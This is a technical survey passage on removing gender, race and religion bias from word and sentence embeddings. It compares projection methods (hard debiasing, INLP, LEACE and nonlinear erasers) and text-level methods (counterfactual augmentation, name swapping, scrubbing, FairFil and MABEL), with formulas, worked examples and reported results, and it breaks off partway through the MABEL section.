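*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended hard debiasing to attributes with several groups. For religion, a set of attribute words might be "synagogue", "church" and "mosque". The method subtracts the set's average vector from each word's vector, pools the results from all the sets and applies PCA as before. The three differences in a set sum to zero, so they span at most two directions. Sent-Debias handles religion the same way, with six sets.

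With two groups, the sign of a vector's component along the bias direction shows which group the vector leans towards. Manzini and colleagues point out that this no longer works with three or more groups, where one can still measure the size of the bias component but there is no clear extreme for each group.

They also proposed a new score, the mean average cosine distance between group words and stereotyped words, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity and a score of 1 is treated as ideal. In word vectors trained on Reddit, hard debiasing raised the score from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. Liang and colleagues report a rise from 0.035 to 0.379 for religion in plain BERT. But a distance of 0.035 means that almost all the sentence vectors point the same way, which is more likely due to the crowding of BERT's vectors than to religious bias. The score can't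 be used to tell which is the cause, because it doesn't compare one group with another.

### What projection assumes

Projection can remove an attribute completely only if the attribute lies along a few directions, an assumption that *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) calls the linear bias subspace hypothesis. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested it on word vectors by building versions of hard debiasing that can also remove nonlinear patterns. These did no better than the linear version, so Vargas and Cotterell conclude that the assumption is suitable, though they allow that another nonlinear method might work better.

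This is fairly weak support, because none of the versions worked well. On the career and family test, the effect size for word2vec fell from 1.62 to 1.33 with the linear method and to between 1.31 and 1.32 with three nonlinear ones. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that other researchers had questioned the effectiveness of the method that Vargas and Cotterell extended.

The seed words also have to identify the right directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of their gender direction, perhaps because people write phrases such as "male nurse". In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed that the estimated gender direction also depends partly on how often the seed words appear in the training text. When they retrained GloVe after doubling the sentences that contain "boy", the length of the difference between the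 vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its angle to the differences for the other pairs also shifted. Later methods such as INLP and LEACE avoid seed words by finding the directions from labelled examples.

Subtracting a direction deletes all the information along it, including some that a task may need. *OSCaR* (2020) gives the example of "pregnant". Projection weakens its association with "female" and "mother", which a system may need to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Liang and colleagues suggest that lost gender information explains some of the lower task scores. A debiased sentence may no longer show whether its pronouns fit the context, which matters for judging grammar. In sentiment data, the labels correlate with gender, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from a shortcut that the classifier should not have used.

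### Stereotyped words still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue in *Lipstick on a Pig* that hard debiasing mostly hides bias instead of removing it. Subtracting one direction out of 300 barely changes how similar most words are to each other. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which people also stereotype as female.

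Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then divided the debiased vectors of these words into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. Men's and women's names remained significantly associated with stereotyped words in all three tests.

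These experiments label each word as male or female by its lean before debiasing, which partly reflects topic. The strongest male-leaning words include "rookie" and "training camp", and the strongest female-leaning ones include "bra" and "petite". An algorithm that separated sport from clothing would score well without representing gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. The 92.5% therefore probably overstates how much gender bias is left. But Gonen and Goldberg's main worry is that a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to favour men through stereotypical cues, and words about sport could still serve as such cues.

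### Replies to Gonen and Goldberg

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that projection does work in a limited sense. GloVe and the main version of word2vec implicitly approximate a table M, in which the entry M(w, x) reflects how often words w and x occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if M(w, man) = M(w, woman). If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and under a further assumption about how the model represents context,

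M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ w · (man − woman)

for some constant λ. Projection makes w perpendicular to the difference between "man" and "woman", so the right-hand side becomes zero.

The guarantee covers only the pairs used to define the subspace. It also requires removing every direction that their differences span, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a single principal component. It doesn't hold if the vectors are rescaled to length 1 beforehand. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a word debiased with "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman", and suggest that this may explain the remaining clusters. Their proof depends on how word vectors arise from counts, so it doesn't apply to sentence encoders such as BERT.

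Removing more directions than Bolukbasi and colleagues did, or applying the projection to more words, reduces the remaining bias but does not eliminate it. Manzini and colleagues counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours leaned towards "muslim", and correlated this count with the profession's own original lean. The correlation was 0.86 before debiasing, 0.77 after they removed one direction, and 0.71 after they removed three. Vargas and Cotterell applied the projection to all words, including gendered ones, and repeated the classifier test. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. However, they may not have tested the same words as Gonen and Goldberg.

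Wang and colleagues instead argue that word frequency distorts the gender direction. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, removes one of the main directions of variation in the vocabulary before applying hard debiasing. They chose the direction whose removal made the clusters match gender least, so an improvement on the clustering test is not surprising.

Their test on an application is stronger evidence. They trained a system to link pronouns to the people they refer to, and compared its scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. On the harder of two sentence types, the gap was 29.0 points with the original GloVe vectors, 19.7 with hard debiasing and 7.7 with Double-Hard Debias. Applying ordinary hard debiasing to all words already reduced it to 10.4. Performance on a general test of the same task barely changed, from 66.5 with the original vectors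 to 66.4 with Double-Hard Debias. Even ordinary hard debiasing removed about a third of the gap, although it had left the stereotyped words in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment easy to separate.

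## What erasing an attribute guarantees and what it leaves behind

Concept erasure transforms embeddings so that a probe can no longer predict a given attribute, which neither hard debiasing nor Sent-Debias guarantees. An exact solution exists for linear probes, but nonlinear probes can often still predict the attribute. When the attribute is associated with the task that the embeddings are for, erasing it unavoidably conflicts with preserving performance on that task.

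### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute. For a binary attribute, the probe has a single weight vector, w, which INLP scales to length 1.
2. Replace each embedding x with x − (x · w)w. The probe now gives every text the same score.
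3. Train a new probe on the results. Stop when it does no better than always guessing the larger group.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because many directions correlate with the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the GloVe vectors of words that lean strongly male or female. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from the data reduced accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing the differences between the words in each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs.

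*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) argues that most of these rounds are unnecessary. The probes in INLP are usually support vector machines, which choose w mainly from the points near the boundary between the groups, so removing w can leave most of the two groups separated. The paper's alternative, mean projection, removes the component along the difference between the groups' average vectors. A single projection reduced accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. It changed 8 of 120 nearest neighbours in a sample of words, whereas INLP changed 43.

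INLP also raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average of 0.478 by following one mean projection with 34 projections in random directions, so the improvement may not come from removing gender. The later rounds of INLP probably do little to remove gender and mostly just reduce the number of dimensions.

### Linear guardedness and equal means

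Embeddings have linear guardedness if no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual losses for training linear classifiers. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that embeddings have this property exactly when all groups have the same mean embedding.

Suppose first that every group has the same mean embedding. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output for the group's mean embedding, so it has the same average output, c, for every group. Under a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as high as the loss at the average output. The predictor therefore does no better than answering c every time.

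Now suppose that the means differ. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean embeddings of women and men. Start with a logistic regression that always predicts p and has zero weight on the embedding X. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights is

−Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is not zero, so a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, which means the constant guess was not the best available. By the same formula, the means are equal exactly when the attribute has zero covariance with every coordinate.

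The guarantee applies to a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose four women have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four men have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression can't use the direction to reduce its loss, but the rule "positive means woman" is still right for six of the eight people. One group can also fill the top of a ranking even when the means are equal. The means are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser, so the guarantee is approximate on new texts.

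### The LEACE formula

Many transformations make the group means equal, including one that maps every text to the same point. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear transformation that does so with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − S⁺PS(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all embeddings. S is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and S⁺ reverses this. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened embeddings covary with the attribute. For a binary attribute, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

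r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Mean projection also subtracts a multiple of δ, but it does not use Σ to compute that multiple. Both methods therefore move a text's embedding along the same line, and whitening changes how far it moves.

For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the data contain equal numbers of women and men, whose mean embeddings are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so δ = (1, 1). Within each group, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1. The first coordinate mostly reflects topic, and its large variance makes it weak evidence of gender. LEACE subtracts (x₁ + 9x₂)/10 from both coordinates, and mean projection subtracts (x₁ + x₂)/2. A text with an unusual topic at (4, 0) moves to (3.6, −0.4) with LEACE and to (2, −2) with mean projection. The average squared change over all texts is 2.3 for LEACE and 5.5 for mean projection.

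### Damage to other information

Belrose and colleagues compared the methods by erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's token vectors. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left enough information for a linear probe to do better than guessing.

They also erased part of speech at every layer of several text-generating models and measured how many bits each model then needed per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits originally, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL, which is identical to mean projection for binary attributes. A model that used only word frequencies would need 2.90. Both methods guarantee linear guardedness, so the difference between them is mostly unnecessary damage.

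The advantage is less clear for demographic attributes. On BERT embeddings of the Bias-in-Bios biographies, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3% with LEACE, and from 80.9% to 75.2% with INLP. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP probe on biographies from a single profession, to hide gender within each profession as well as overall. Haghighatkhah and colleagues pursued the same stricter goal with 28 mean projections, one per profession, instead of 300 INLP probes, and also reached 75.2%. This suggests the stricter goal caused more of the loss than the number of rounds did.

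Belrose and colleagues also measured the gap between women and men in the share of people in each profession who were classified correctly. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 on average across professions. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, even though gender was still linearly guarded.

### Nonlinear probes

Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. In the earlier example of Sent-Debias, the projected sentences about women and about men have the same average, so gender is linearly guarded, but the size of the third coordinate still reveals it. In the GloVe experiments, a small neural network recovered the gender lean of words with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection.

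LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), tries to match the groups' whole distributions. It searches for an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²).

Here x and x′ are random texts from one group, y and y′ are random texts from the other, and k is close to 1 for nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD worked better after an initial LEACE step, because LEOPARD alone had difficulty removing strong linear signals.

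The table gives their results for BERT embeddings of biographies. KRaM is an earlier nonlinear method.

| Embeddings | Accuracy of nonlinear gender probe | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, r = 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, r = 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD hid gender almost completely, but even the milder version lowered accuracy on profession by 14.5 points. It did less well on tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment while hiding whether the tweet was in African American English. LEOPARD lowered the probe's accuracy on the hidden attribute from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%, whereas KRaM lowered them to 53.7% and 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger put this down to the limits of a linear projection when the embeddings encode an attribute nonlinearly.

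A failed probe is also weak evidence that the attribute is gone, because a different probe might succeed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained several nonlinear probes on each method's output and reported the most accurate. On biographies, after erasure with the best earlier method, a probe could still predict gender 8 points better than guessing from ordinary BERT embeddings and 14 points better from fine-tuned ones. The comparison included KRaM, for which Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured only 3 points above guessing.

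Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, transforms the embeddings gradually with a series of neural networks. Each network reduces the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships. Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to near chance on every dataset, but how much accuracy was lost on other tasks depended heavily on the encoder and the data. With embeddings from a DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available during erasure, accuracy for profession fell only slightly. When Akbari and colleagues strengthened the association between race and sentiment in the tweets, however, erasing race reduced accuracy for sentiment more.

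None of these results is a guarantee, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) comes closer to one. It trains an encoder that maps an embedding to a vector z, and a decoder that reconstructs the embedding from z and the attribute. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between z and the attribute, measured by HSIC. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, no probe can recover the attribute from z, and z keeps all the other information in the embedding.

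However, nothing ensures that training reaches this point. The proof also assumes that the rest of the text's content is independent of the attribute, which is false for biographies because profession and gender are associated. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, and found in simulations that small departures from it did little harm. On the biographies, they report a better trade-off than Obliviator's.

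### Protecting the task signal

LEACE minimises the total change to the embeddings, without regard to which information a task needs. If the directions for gender and profession are similar, removing one also removes part of the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLINCE, which an early version of the paper spells SPLICE. It is a projection P that satisfies two conditions:

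P Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P Cov(X, W) = Cov(X, W).

Here Z is the attribute and W is the task label. The first condition is linear guardedness with respect to Z, and the second keeps the covariance between the embeddings and W unchanged. SPLINCE makes the smallest change to the embeddings that meets both conditions. No such change exists if the embeddings' covariance with Z points in the same direction as their covariance with W.

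Holstege and colleagues prove that the second condition doesn't affect the predictions of a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the two-coordinate example, LEACE turns a text into (x₁ − x₂) times (0.9, −0.1), and mean projection turns it into (x₁ − x₂) times (0.5, −0.5). A retrained classifier can rescale its weights to make the same predictions from either output. The same is true of all projections that delete the same direction, including SPLINCE. The choice of projection matters only if the training uses regularisation or the later layers stay fixed.

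Holstege and colleagues tested the second case by projecting the last layer of Llama models, which had to complete sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has one score for how male it is by stereotype and another for how male it is by definition. The definition score separates "waiter" from "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-point increase in each score multiplies the odds that Llama 2 7B continues with "he" instead of "she", so a value of 1 means no effect.

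| Projection | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE also kept the effect of definitions, but overshot the original effect by about half. In Llama 3 8B, though, the effect of definitions fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE. So keeping the covariance fixed protects useful information but doesn't keep the model's behaviour the same.

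In classifiers retrained with regularisation to recognise biographies of professors, SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE and SAL grew as the association between gender and being a professor in the training data became stronger. This was true both overall and for the gender and profession combination with the lowest accuracy. However, SPLINCE can distort embeddings more than LEACE does, and it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

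### When the task and the attribute are associated

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem is the goal itself. Global guardedness hides an attribute across all texts, while within-task guardedness hides it among texts with the same task label, for example among nurses and, separately, among everyone else. The paper proves that if the task and the attribute are associated, embeddings with any linear task signal cannot have both kinds of guardedness.

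In a simple case, let W be 1 for nurses and Z be 1 for women, and suppose that the mean embedding for each combination is aW + bZ, where a and b are vectors. Suppose also that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The women's mean is then 0.8a + b and the men's is 0.2a. Global guardedness requires these to be equal, which forces b = −0.6a. The means, as multiples of a, are:

| | Not a nurse | Nurse | Whole group |
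|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Women | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A linear probe on the whole population cannot detect gender. But among nurses, the average for women is 0.6a below the average for men, so a probe on nurses alone can detect the difference, and a linear classifier for nursing will score female nurses lower on average than male nurses. This gap disappears only if a = 0, which also removes the linear signal for nursing.

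The proof doesn't need the additive assumption. Let X now be the erased embedding, q the share of nurses, and c₁ and c₀ the covariance of X with gender among nurses and among others. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of women in these two classes, and m₁ and m₀ their mean embeddings. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Global guardedness makes the left side zero. If nursing is associated with gender and the embeddings keep a linear signal for nursing, the last term is nonzero. So c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, and gender remains linearly detectable within at least one class.

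SPLINCE doesn't avoid this, because it keeps the task signal by design, and a perfect nonlinear eraser doesn't avoid it either. He et al. show that if embeddings are fully independent of gender but still carry information about nursing, they must depend on gender among people with the same task label. The conflict may help explain why the gap between women and men grew again when Belrose et al. retrained their classifier, since that gap compares people within the same profession.

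The right goal depends on the use. Under global guardedness, any linear model gives men and women the same average score across all occupations combined. Under within-task guardedness, it gives the same average score to men and women who share a task label. He et al., who are concerned with privacy, argue that if a recipient is allowed to learn the task label, an eraser should hide only what the embedding reveals about the attribute beyond what the label already does.

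### Erasing within each task class

Their method, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses the LEACE formula with a different P, which projects onto the whitened versions of c₀ and c₁, computed from the original embeddings. It therefore removes at most two directions for a binary task and attribute. Fitting it requires examples with both task and attribute labels, but applying it to new embeddings requires neither.

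In the nursing example, TC-LEACE removes b and keeps a signal for nursing, as long as a and b point in different directions. If a′ is what remains of a, the women's mean is 0.8a′ and the men's is 0.2a′. A linear probe can therefore still get some information about gender from how nurse-like a biography is. This leakage is the tradeoff for treating male and female nurses alike.

He and colleagues tested the method only on images, although the theorem applies to any embeddings, including those of text. In 19,237 chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would get 0.5. The attacker knows the diagnosis and tries to detect the tube among patients with the same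 diagnosis.

| Embeddings | Linear classifier for collapsed lung | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, without measurably increasing what the attacker could learn. With both methods, the attacker still did much better than guessing, mainly because neither protects against nonlinear probes. In a second experiment, on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. Across all the pairs, the improvement for linear classifiers was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

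## Swapping or deleting demographic words in the text

A developer can try to reduce demographic bias by changing the text itself, either by swapping words such as "she" and "he" in the training data or by deleting them before encoding. Erasers such as LEACE instead correct vectors that an encoder has already produced, and they learn from texts labelled by gender. Swapping or deleting words usually requires no labels, because the words themselves show the gender, but it requires a list of demographic words or a language model that can find them. It also leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

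### What a counterfactual pair assumes

If two texts differ only in their demographic words, any difference between their embeddings must come from those words. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), which examines language models in hiring, assumes that changing a résumé's demographic details should barely affect its relevance to a job posting, which is why such a difference is a problem. Social scientists use the same logic in correspondence audits, sending employers matched résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses language models to write matched résumés, because writing them by hand for every new version of a hiring system would cost too much.

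Training on such pairs also assumes that the swapped text makes sense and otherwise has the same content, and that the swapped words are the only source of the bias. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021) state the second assumption in *FairFil* and call it reasonable. It is doubtful for real texts, since women's and men's biographies also differ in the jobs, schools and hobbies they mention.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

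Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) applies swapping to a whole training corpus:

1. Compile a list of word pairs, such as "woman" and "man". Lu and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, used 124 pairs.
2. Copy the corpus and replace each listed word in the copy with its partner. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "The man cleaned the kitchen".
3. Train on the original and the copy together. Word vectors start from scratch, while an encoder such as BERT usually continues its earlier training, in which it predicts hidden words.

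Suppose "nurse" appears with "she" in 80 sentences and with "he" in 20. In the doubled corpus, it appears with each pronoun in 100 sentences, so a model predicting the pronoun gains nothing by preferring "she".

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) continued training BERT and several related models this way in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. Their bias score compares the probabilities a model gives to paired words in sentences about professions. For "he" and "she" in the base version of BERT, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. A large drop is unsurprising, because the models were trained to predict hidden words in balanced text. The drop is weak evidence about bias in the pooled embedding of a whole document.

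Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) object in *It's All in the Name* that doubling a corpus makes it statistically unnatural. For example, almost every word then occurs an even number of times. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the demographic words in each document with a probability of 0.5 and keeps only one version. On average, "nurse" would then appear with each pronoun 50 times.

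### Swapping names

Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when the words referred to a named person, so that "Elizabeth … she … queen" would not become "Elizabeth … he … king". Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this can strengthen a bias. If a text calls Tom a successful executive and then refers to him as "he", the pronoun stays the same in both the original and the swapped copy, so the combined corpus links "he" to executives twice as often.

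Their solution is to swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US Social Security records and matched them on how common each name is and how exclusively one gender uses it. Matching on frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", which many men also have, while matching on exclusivity alone could pair "James" with the much rarer "Sybil". A separate program identifies whether words such as "Rose" and "Mark" are names in a given sentence.

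Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec on news articles and on Wikipedia, then repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests for stereotyped words that still cluster by gender. Substitution with names reduced the purity of the clusters by 58% on the news articles and 39% on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing, which uses projection, reduced it by only 11% and 1% with the same names. After substitution, a classifier could still recover the original gender lean of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that some of the remaining clustering may be legitimate. For example, "engineer" and "car" both lean male, but they are also related for reasons that have little to do with gender.

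Swapping also preserved more of the useful information about gender. Without debiasing, the news vectors had a 9.3% error rate on analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The best version of hard debiasing raised the rate to 27.1%, while swapping lowered it. Hard debiasing did slightly better on association tests. The vectors in the swapping tests were trained only on altered text. An encoder already trained on billions of unaltered words may change less.

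### Sentences that do not survive a swap

In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) applied Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method to real biographies and found some failures, two of which are in the table.

| Original | After the swap | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The woman cleaned the kitchen | The man cleaned the kitchen | None |
| Her teacher was proud of her | His teacher was proud of his | "Her" can mean "his" or "him" |
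| … her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy | … his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy | Listed words have other meanings |
| Laura … teaching herself some Python | Anthony … teaching herself some Python | "Herself" is not on the list |
| She returned to work after her pregnancy | He returned to work after his pregnancy | Implausible |
| Michelle Bachelet was Chile's first female president | Michael Bachelet was Chile's first male president | False |

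Software that labels parts of speech can determine whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and a longer list can include "herself". Sentences about pregnancy are harder to swap because, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues note, words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no natural partner. A developer could leave such sentences unswapped, which would preserve the link between pregnancy and women that most search engine users probably want. The list can also introduce bias. Pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word, although most people now use it for anyone.

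Swapping gendered words takes more than a word list in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, "la enfermera está cansada" ("the nurse is tired") becomes "el enfermero está cansado" for a man, so the article, noun and adjective all change. But "la mesa" ("the table") must stay feminine, because its gender has nothing to do with people. Tokpo and Calders describe a 2019 method by Zmigrod and colleagues that analyses the grammar of each sentence to find the words that must agree.

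### Scrubbing

Scrubbing might turn "She has been a nurse for ten years" into "They have been a nurse for ten years". A developer can apply it when encoding text, without retraining anything. It also doesn't require a plausible counterpart for each word, since "queen" can become "monarch" rather than "king".

Scrubbing removes useful information along with the bias. "She told him that his patient had recovered" becomes "They told them that their patient had recovered", which no longer shows whose patient it was. A search for clinics that treat women would work poorly on documents with the word "women" deleted.

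Scrubbing is also incomplete. If the list of words to remove contains only pronouns and titles, "She chaired her sorority's alumnae fund" still points to a woman through "sorority" and "alumnae". Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, examined a 50-million-token corpus in which other researchers had replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones and gendered pronouns with "they". On a scale from 0 to 0.5, this had reduced the imbalance between counts of male and female words only from 0.216 to 0.145, with male words still in the majority. Even careful scrubbing leaves implicit cues in the embeddings of biographies, according to *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026).

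### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can use context to avoid some of the errors in the table. Tokpo and Calders began with ordinary swaps, then used one model to find words that looked out of place and another, BART, to replace them. They then trained BART on the corrected pairs to write counterfactuals directly. On biographies, the resulting text was hardly more fluent than text from name-based swapping (perplexity 59.7 versus 59.8; lower is better). The improvement was larger on online comments, where perplexity fell from 109.5 to 92.8.

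Görge and colleagues leave out sentences that appear to be about politics or history, which avoids cases like Bachelet's. A language model chooses most of the replacement words, and a language model also checks for errors of grammar and fact. However, fine-tuning text-generating models on data from their full procedure, which also removes stereotyped sentences, did not consistently improve scores on bias benchmarks. They also warn that further training can change a bias score by itself. A fair test therefore compares the fine-tuned model with one trained on the unchanged text.

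*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes Context-CDA, which does more than correct errors. After an ordinary swap, Llama 3 8B rewrites the sentence to add context. The method then discards the 30% of rewrites with the most uncertain meaning, as measured with the model being trained. The table shows the results for BERT. The ideal score is 50 for stereotypes and 100 for language modelling.

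| Training | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |

The main benefit is that BERT kept nearly all of its ability to predict words. The method reduced bias only slightly more than ordinary CDA did, and the two performed about equally well on two of three downstream tests. Parihar and colleagues did not include a model trained on rewritten but unswapped text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the swaps. The added context may also bring back the stereotypes that the swap was meant to balance, if Llama adds different details to a sentence about a woman than to one about a man.

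### FairFil

The methods so far train a model to predict words. FairFil instead trains directly on pairs of sentence embeddings. It leaves BERT unchanged and adds a filter, a one-layer neural network that turns each embedding into a new one. Let dᵢ be the filtered embedding of sentence i, dᵢ′ that of its swapped version, and wᵢ the vector of a gendered word in the sentence. For a batch of N sentences, the loss is

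L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp g(dᵢ, dᵢ′) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp g(dᵢ, dⱼ′) ) ] + βP,

P = (1/N) Σᵢ [ log q(wᵢ | dᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(wⱼ | dᵢ) ].

The first term is contrastive. A small network, g, scores how well two embeddings match, and the loss falls when each sentence matches its own swapped version better than the others. The filter can't minimize this loss by mapping every sentence to the same point, because all pairs would then get the same score.

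The second term, weighted by β, penalises the mutual information between the filtered embedding and the gendered word, which is how much the embedding reveals about the word. Another network, q, learns to predict the word's vector from the embedding. P is high when q predicts the right word better than it predicts the gendered words of other sentences. This term is needed because the contrastive term doesn't force the filter to remove gender if g learns to ignore it. Gender could even help g find the right partner, since the partner always has the opposite gender.

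Cheng and colleagues trained FairFil on about 183,000 sentences from the same sources as Sent-Debias. BERT's average effect size across six association tests fell from 0.354 to 0.179 with the contrastive term alone and to 0.150 with both terms. Sent-Debias reduced it to 0.256. On three fine-tuned versions of BERT, FairFil also produced a lower average effect size than Sent-Debias and reduced task performance by at most 1.1 points.

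All six scores improved for plain BERT, but only two of six did for the version fine-tuned on sentiment. Its average still fell, mainly because one very large score dropped from 1.153 to 0.099. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether a probe could recover gender, although the penalty is meant to reduce this kind of leakage.

### MABEL

He, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *MABEL*, retrain the encoder itself. Their data come from two collections of sentence pairs in which the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis. They keep pairs with at least one gendered word and add a swapped copy of each. The loss has three parts:

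L = (1 − α)L_contrastive + αL_alignment + λL_words.

The contrastive part brings each premise closer to its own hypothesis and moves it away from the others in the batch. L_words is BERT's original task of predicting hidden words. The alignment part is specific to debiasing:

L_alignment = (1/m) Σᵢ [sim(p̂ᵢ, ĥᵢ) − sim(pᵢ, hᵢ)]²,

where p and h are the embeddings of a premise and its hypothesis, p̂ and ĥ are those of the swapped versions, and m is the number of pairs. Suppose that "Someone is fixing a bike" has a similarity of 0.7 with "A girl is repairing a bicycle" and 0.8 with the same sentence about a boy. The pair then adds (0.1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and training reduces the gap.

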